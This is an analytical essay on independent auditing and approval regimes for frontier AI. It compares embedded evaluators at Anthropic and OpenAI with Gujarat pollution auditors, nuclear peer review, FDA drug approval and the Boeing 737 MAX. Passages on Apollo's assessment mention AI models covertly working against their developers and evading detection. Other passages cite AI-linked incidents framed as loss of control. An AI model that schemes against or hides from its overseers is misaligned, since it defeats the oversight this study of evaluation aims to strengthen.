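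An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that disliked METR's reports could stop cooperating, which would leave METR with much less to assess.

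An assessor who sees only the documents a company provides can check the reasoning in them but will struggle to notice omissions. The terms of publication matter just as much, because an assessor who has full access but publishes no findings may help the company while leaving the public no better informed.

The assessor also needs to keep its test questions secret from the company, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its AILuminate test privately and keeps some questions in reserve. Researchers at Google DeepMind have written about a test in which Google cannot see the evaluator's questions.

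An "audit" can mean anything from a few days with a model to permanent access. A framework from the organisation AVERI defines four levels of assurance, meant to stop companies from passing off a brief look as a thorough inspection. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these terms matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the terms for some plants but not others.

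Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while the necessary work at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

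The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A lottery placed about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
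3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants that were still under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the two groups at the same time, which is more reliable than comparing plants before and after a reform, because something else may have changed in between.

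| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| False passes, as a share of all passes | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 12 |

If auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, as the last row assumes, about a third of passes under the old rules were wrong. Auditors also seem to have chosen their false figures carefully. For soot and other particles in boiler smoke, they reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. Readings in that range look acceptable without looking suspiciously good. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

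The new rules cut false passes by about four fifths. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

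The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It closed plants, threatened to close them or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The auditors could not close plants themselves. Their reports reduced pollution because plant managers expected the regulator to act on them.

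Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, so the experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on each other. Re-checks achieve little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, as does random assignment if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. Over a longer period, the auditors and the people re-checking them might have learned to collude.

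These results look more hopeful than the experiments on biased auditors, where paying advisers differently did not significantly change their private estimates. But the Gujarat auditors were mostly misreporting something that another person could measure again. An evaluator can likewise repeat another evaluator's hacking test on the same AI model. A judgement that the risk from a model is low is much harder to re-check, and an honest evaluator can still be biased towards the company.

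### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including how it trains them. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI also promised its assessors "editorial independence".

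In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The talks also covered having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a rival, but those details can also be the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

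Later in October Anthropic announced terms that were much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

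According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic also expects its evaluators to be financially independent, for example by owning none of its shares and taking no funding from it. The arrangement with METR is therefore fairly strong on payment, access and publication, but its main weakness is that Anthropic chose METR.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic will consider giving it more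 access and freedom after the review.

Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports while new evaluators learn how its models work. That caution is sensible with a new partner, but an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be agreeable in its first reviews. The Gujarat auditors had a similar reason to be lenient under the old rules, because they wanted the plant to hire them again.

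### OpenAI's November pilot

Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz described the terms in his newsletter.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
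| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company missed | One training run, though METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

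Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo can examine training data and put questions to versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

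The rules on publication are more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not learn what information was missing. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, which would leave readers to take the conclusion on trust.

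Critics soon pointed out that the assessors had far less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement will probably deter employees who want to report a problem discreetly.

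Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and thought the four partners were credible, but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR, whose investigation of the Hugging Face attack had been informative, had also asked to study internal incidents.

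OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. A pilot is a reasonable way to discover which rules work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. But the pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and the assessors can't make him provide it.

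### Guests of the company

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies will capture the evaluators they invite to work inside them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines.

Karpf argues that evaluators' pay will threaten their independence. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that while doing similar work beside its employees, with similar skills, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the employees, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

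The evidence that outside evaluators are independent is mixed so far. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write such a review. But the criticism did not stop a launch, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that cost it billions of dollars. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests some independence. But its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

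Enron also shows that requiring audits by law does not make auditors independent. American law already required public companies to have outside audits, but Enron still chose and paid its auditor. The plants in Gujarat also chose and paid theirs, even though the regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity if it skipped an audit. Karpf is right that outside reviewers depend on the company that invites them, but auditors required by law can depend on their clients just as much.

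Compulsion is more useful for obtaining information. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over records relevant to such a claim, which none of the four assessors can do.

### Turning the audit into a duty

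Illinois's SB 315, two California bills (SB 813 and AB 1405) and a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, all address outside audits of AI. When audits are mandatory, a company can't choose whether anyone examines it. The effect then depends on the details that mattered in Gujarat, starting with who picks the auditor.

An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to take part without a legal duty. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, the one that passed nearly everybody would attract the most business. The state could withdraw a lax certifier's designation, but only if it could detect that the certifier was lax.

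AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A public register would make it easier to trace an auditor with a bad record. But Gujarat also certified its auditors and could decertify them, and they kept reporting false passes until someone began repeating their measurements.

A law modelled on the Gujarat reform would go further. A public body would assign the auditors, all developers would pay into a common fund, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. But while Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a random draw would have few candidates. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, which would save effort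 but give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

### Review by other companies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body for AI. The American nuclear industry has had a similar body since 1979. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, a presidential commission told nuclear companies to set and police their own standards of excellence, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

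About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each nuclear plant to watch the crew at work and grade the plant. INPO cannot close a plant, and it keeps the grades from the public. But a poor grade embarrasses the executive who runs the plant, because the chief executives of the other companies learn how each plant has done. It also raises the plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets them.

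Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies share some of this risk, since OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face brought scrutiny on its competitors too. Engineers from rival companies would also know what to look for, which few outsiders do.

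INPO is hard for AI companies to copy for two reasons. In 1979 most American power companies sold electricity in separate territories, so a company lost little by showing another how it ran its reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers, and they were reluctant to let even a non-profit evaluator move between them. Nuclear companies also ran broadly similar reactors, so they could agree on good practice, while AI companies have not yet agreed on how to measure a model's capability.

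Secrecy may encourage staff to speak openly to INPO's reviewers, but it also prevents the public from judging INPO. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's reviews nor the federal regulator's inspections had caught it in time.

Peer pressure also has limits when a company does not care what its peers think. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. By then the plant was earning nothing, and its owners needed the regulator's permission to restart it.

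## What permission regimes do in other industries

A permission regime lets an outside body keep a new product from the public until it is satisfied with the product. The nuclear regulator had similar power over the Peach Bottom plant, which it could keep shut until the owners satisfied it. Drug regulators have kept out some terrible medicines this way, but they have also held back good ones, and some patients died waiting for them.

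### From application to withdrawal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates US drug companies long before they have a drug to sell. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) describes the rules Congress passed in 1962, which still shape the process. A company sends the FDA its plan for testing a drug on people and its earlier laboratory results, and the FDA can change or stop the tests at any point. The company then applies for approval, and it may sell the drug only if the FDA finds that the drug is safe and does what the company claims.

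The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, so an unclear result keeps the drug off the market. For products that need no approval, the burden usually falls on the regulator. A regulator that wants to force a car recall has to show that the car is defective or breaks a standard, and the car stays on the road if the evidence is unclear.

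The standard of evidence is how strong the proof must be. In a typical drug trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, and a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. But a stricter standard also makes more good drugs fail, and meeting it takes larger, slower trials.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which statistical significance threshold for drug approval would minimize expected harm, counting both the approval of ineffective drugs and the rejection of effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, the best threshold was 27.9%, compared with the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, 2.5% was too lax.

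Suppose that 200 of 1,000 experimental drugs work, and that trials at the usual threshold pass 80% of those and 2.5% of the rest. Then 160 working drugs and 20 useless ones pass. If the threshold is loosened so that 27.9% of useless drugs pass, and the trials stay the same size, about 197 working drugs and 223 useless ones pass. A dying patient with no alternative might reasonably accept those odds, while someone who could live for decades without treatment probably would not.

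The regulator's work continues after approval. A side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. Doctors and companies therefore report problems as more people take the drug, and the FDA can change the drug's label or withdraw approval.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator can make two opposite errors. It can approve a harmful product, or it can block or delay a good one.

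Suppose companies have 20 new products ready for sale. Nineteen would each save 100 lives a year, and the other would kill 10,000 people before anyone stopped it. Nobody knows which one is harmful. If a one-year review delays them all, 1,900 people (19 × 100) die whom the good products would have saved. If the review has a 50% chance of catching the harmful product, it saves 5,000 lives on average, so it is worthwhile. It would not be if the harmful product would kill fewer than 3,800 people.

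| Deaths the harmful product would cause | Lives lost to delay | Expected lives saved by the review | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,900 | 5,000 | 3,100 saved |
| 3,800 | 1,900 | 1,900 | None |
| 3,000 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 400 lost |

Even in the first row, more review is not always better. A second year of review would lead to another 1,900 deaths, so it would have to raise the chance of catching the harmful product by at least 19 percentage points to save as many lives. Permanently refusing one good product by mistake would lead to 2,000 deaths over 20 years, more than the one-year delay to all 19 good products.

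The number of deaths in the first column depends partly on how quickly someone would notice the harm and withdraw the product. Good monitoring after release therefore makes review before release less valuable, as long as the harm appears quickly and stops when people stop using the product.

Delays attract less blame than bad approvals, partly because the victims of delay are harder to see. A family knows which drug injured their child, but a patient who dies of an untreated disease may never hear that a treatment was under review. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions outsiders will judge in hindsight. This regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information. Developers usually have the opposite bias, so moving the decision to a regulator replaces one bias with another.

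### Thalidomide and the cost of stricter rules

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, and many of them died. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961.

In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the evidence for its safety was poor. She grew more worried when she read reports of nerve damage in adults. She did not know that the drug caused malformations, but her refusals kept it off the American market until doctors elsewhere discovered them. Her insistence on proper evidence protected Americans, but they also benefited from a warning that came from the harm to European families. A country that approves products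 late can learn from countries that approve them early, though not every country can wait for others to go first.

The thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass the stricter law of 1962, but as Peltzman points out, the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old law. That law let the FDA refuse an unsafe drug within 180 days. The new law removed the time limit, required proof that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over trials on people. Thalidomide most clearly justified the last change, because doctors had been giving the unapproved drug to American patients as an experiment, with little supervision.

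Peltzman tried to measure the losses the new law caused. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the law was responsible, he built a statistical model of the years before it, based mainly on the size of the drug market. The model predicted that without the law, companies would have gone on introducing about 41 a year. Britain did not have the American law. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

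He concluded that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Critics later blamed the FDA for a "drug lag". By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation.

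Peltzman's model uses only 15 years of data, so it is weak evidence for blaming the whole decline on the law. The British comparison makes his conclusion more plausible, since a worldwide shortage of good ideas should have affected both countries. But he left the law's effect on drug safety to a separate study, so the 5–10% figure omits one of the main benefits Congress wanted. Thalidomide shows the value of having someone who can refuse an unsafe drug, which is a separate matter from the cost of further requirements that Peltzman estimated. The political scientist David Seidman described the policy world's response to studies of this kind as "exceedingly chilly".

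In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for quicker reviews, which tested whether the agency could work faster without doing much harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Their extreme upper bound was about 56,000 years of life lost.

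These figures suggest that the FDA had been too slow, not that it had demanded too much evidence, because the fees paid for more reviewers to read the same sort of application. The drawback is that the FDA now depends on the industry for much of its money. A company pays the application fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so the FDA has less incentive to please the company than the pollution auditors in Gujarat had to please the plants, since the auditors needed the plants to hire them again.

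*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because the vaccines helped the whole economy recover as well as protecting people's health. Mulligan also points out that many patients waiting for an approved treatment take something else that the FDA does not regulate, which may be useless or dangerous. Strict regulation can therefore expose people to risks outside the regulator's oversight.

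### Medical devices in Europe and America

Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because many of the same products went through both the European and American systems. To sell a high-risk device such as an artificial heart valve in Europe, a company needs a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that the company chooses and pays. Until recently, these bodies could accept much less clinical evidence than the FDA required.

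*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new devices for the heart, the bones and joints, or the nervous system that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices that reached Europe first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that reached the United States first. After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, the researchers estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices that reached Europe first. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, but even its low end indicates a higher rate for those devices.

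The difference may not be entirely due to the quality of the reviews. Companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first because approval was easier to get there. Of the 232 devices in the Europe-first group, 103 had no American approval, and some of their makers may never have applied. Alerts and recalls are also only a rough measure of harm, since they cover both minor faults and fatal ones. Outsiders could not easily judge the devices for themselves, because companies had published the main trial results for only about half of the 75 devices that the researchers counted as major innovations.

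European patients got good devices sooner. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe and found that American approval came three to seven years later and that only seven of the devices had FDA market approval.

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) weighed earlier access against better information. They used data on stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open, to estimate how much testing would bring the greatest total benefit to patients and companies. In their model, the American requirements were close to the best policy, while Europe would have gained from more testing. In an article for the London School of Economics, they estimated that the best trial length was 16 to 17 months or more beyond the old European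 requirements. They warned against carelessly applying the result to other products. Europe has since increased its clinical requirements.

Regulators also have to decide which devices need a full review, and they can wrongly exempt a dangerous device whose faults the review might have caught. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviewed the research on both systems. A commentary on it, *Medical Device Regulation*, highlights a study of the FDA's high-risk recalls over five years. The study found that for 78% of the recalled devices, the FDA had either not classed the device as high-risk when assessing it or not required a review. Most devices are in the lower-risk groups, so a large share of recalls would come from there even if the sorting were good.

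### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines could not fly passengers in the Boeing 737 MAX until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in 2017. But since 2005, the FAA has let manufacturers test and certify many parts of an aircraft on its behalf, according to *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018). The law still required the FAA's permission, but Boeing's own employees did much of the testing and judged much of the evidence.

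The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines could push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

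Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during design, and important FAA staff did not know. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and from pilots. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The mistake was partly a lack of social expertise, because the software's safety depended on how surprised pilots would behave.

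The committee also reported that in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees were in much the same position as safety reviewers at an AI company, though they formally had the government's authority.

The FAA was also slow to withdraw its permission. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, and the FAA followed two days later.

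The FAA has good reason to delegate certification work to manufacturers. It could never employ as many specialists as they do, and those specialists often know best what might go wrong. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years from February 2009 without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers were doing much of the certification. Delegation is most dangerous when a company changes something the regulator believes it already understands. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it.

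### Cars and driver assistance

Car makers certify their own cars in the United States, but in the European Union they need type approval. A national authority has to check a representative vehicle before a company can sell cars of that type. The approval applies throughout the Union, and the company can choose which country's authority to apply to, so a lenient authority may attract more business.

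Road death rates do not show which system is safer. The United States has about 12 deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with fewer than 5 in the European Union, but Americans also drive further, in heavier vehicles and on different roads.

Approval can also fail when a company knows exactly what the test will be. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. European authorities and the American environmental regulator had approved these cars. The United States requires approval for a car's emissions, though not for its crash safety. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. A European law that took effect in 2020 requires countries to test cars already on sale and allows fines of up to €30,000 per car.

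The two safety systems have treated driver assistance very differently. Tesla gave Full Self-Driving, which the driver must supervise at all times, to selected American customers in 2020 and offered it to all North American buyers in 2022. No federal standard covers how well such a system must drive, so Tesla could release it without approval.

The American regulator can still act afterwards. In December 2023, after an investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change the warnings in Autopilot, its simpler system. The regulator later reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in foreseeable ways. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving, after reports that some had run red lights or broken other traffic laws.

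European steering rules long kept such systems out. New international rules for driver assistance took effect in September 2024, but at the end of 2025 the Dutch authority was still assessing Tesla's system. By then, European drivers had waited five years longer than the first Americans. Whether the wait led to more deaths or fewer depends on whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla's published crash figures do not settle this, because they compare different cars on different roads.

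### Approval, liability or both

Economists have tried to work out when products need approval and when the threat of lawsuits is enough. In a 1984 paper, Shavell considered four factors: who knows more about the risk, the chance that the company can't pay, the chance that its victims never sue, and how much each system costs to run.

A regulator that knows less than the company may demand an expensive test that does little good and overlook a cheap one that would help. Liability leaves the choice of tests to the company, and courts have to act only when someone gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to look at every product. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that for every dollar victims receive in compensation, legal and other costs come to at least another dollar.

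Courts could correct for hard-to-trace harms by raising the damages. If they can link a harm to the company responsible only one time in five, they can make that company pay five times the harm, so that it pays the correct amount on average. But in the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the award would be $500 billion. The more a court raises damages, the more likely it is that the company cannot pay them.

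Negligence, the usual form of liability, has another gap. A company pays only if it took less care than it should have. A court can ask whether the company ran the proper tests, but it rarely asks whether the company should have been developing such products at all. A company that takes reasonable care each time can therefore release too many risky products without paying for the harm.

Shavell concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one. A regulator sets a minimum that applies to everyone, including companies that could never pay for a disaster. Liability then gives a company a reason to do more than the minimum if it knows its product is unusually dangerous.

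Henry and colleagues (2022) add the question of when to stop testing in the final version of their paper. In their model, each new result changes the probability that a product is good. Society should abandon the product if that probability falls too low and launch it if it rises high enough. People continue to learn about the product after launch, and it should come off the market if the probability falls below a second cutoff. This cutoff is lower than the one for launch because withdrawal ends both the learning and the product's benefits. To illustrate with invented figures, a product might need a 90% probability of being good to enter the market but only 60% to stay.

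An unregulated company in this model would launch immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same from a good product as from a bad one. Making the company pay for all the harm its product causes solves this problem if the company also captures all the benefit. But a vaccine maker, for example, earns nothing from people who stay healthy because their neighbours took the vaccine. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would test and sell too few vaccines.

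Henry and colleagues recommend both approval and liability for products that bring little benefit to anyone except their makers. For products with large wider benefits, they recommend lenient approval and less liability or none. The Supreme Court has shielded some approved medical devices from lawsuits, and Henry and colleagues would give that protection only to products with large wider benefits. They think existing practice roughly fits this pattern.

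| Product | Approval before sale | Checks after sale | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consumer products | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Lenient | Some | Important |
| Medicines | Clinical trials | Some | Rare |

The last entry is debatable, since American patients can still sue drug companies over approved drugs. The 737 MAX is a more serious difficulty. Boeing had every reason to fear lawsuits, and the crashes cost it billions of dollars, but liability did not prevent them. As with Titan, the threat of lawsuits works only if the company sees the danger.

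### Limited trials before wide release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that requiring approval was not enough, because developers would still create products that were too risky. They recommended combining compulsory testing with liability, which would come close to the best outcome without requiring anyone to seek approval.

In that version, developers and the public agreed about the risks. The new version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), assumes that developers are more optimistic and reaches a different conclusion. In the earlier example, release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 1%. A developer that keeps all the benefit and pays for all the harm will still release the product if it believes the risk is 0.5% when it is really 5%, because it greatly underestimates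 how much it should expect to pay.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. But to set exactly the right charge, it would have to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their bills by pretending to be more worried than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend that the regulator allow full release at once if the uncertainty is small. Otherwise, they say, it should require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. Developers might run trials voluntarily, and the economists cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example. But in their model, an unregulated developer tests on too many people because it ignores most of the harm the trial may do to others.

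The value of a trial depends on how quickly a small group can reveal a danger. In the model, a trial with m users produces useful information with probability

(m/k)ᵃ,

where k is the number of users that would produce it for certain, and a is a number between 0 and 1. A lower value of a means that small trials are more informative. Suppose that k is one million and that 10,000 people take part. If a is 0.1, the trial has a 63% chance of producing the information, but if a is 0.5, it has only a 10% chance. Some social effects might not appear until nearly everybody uses the product, and then no small trial would help much.

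Some financial regulators let companies try new services on a limited number of customers. Britain introduced these "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea.

The model favours the regulator because the economists measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. If the developer's optimism turned out to be justified, the same policy would delay good products for no reason. The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, therefore explains what to do if developers are too optimistic, but does not show that they are.

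### The case for innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known case against requiring approval in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, public education and people's ability to adapt.

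He thinks that policies based on imagined worst cases prevent the best cases from happening. Nobody can count the products that an approval process has discouraged, because most of them never existed. Peltzman tried to count missing medicines, but he had earlier years and another country to compare with. Approval also tends to favour large, established companies, which can pay for lawyers and wait out long delays more easily than a newcomer can.

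Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s the US government chose not to require approval for new online services, and American companies then built many of the most successful ones. The example shows how much people can gain from an industry that needs no permission. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a bad shopping website could usually be fixed or closed before it did much damage. Such a product would be far down the table in the earlier calculation, where a review costs more than it saves.

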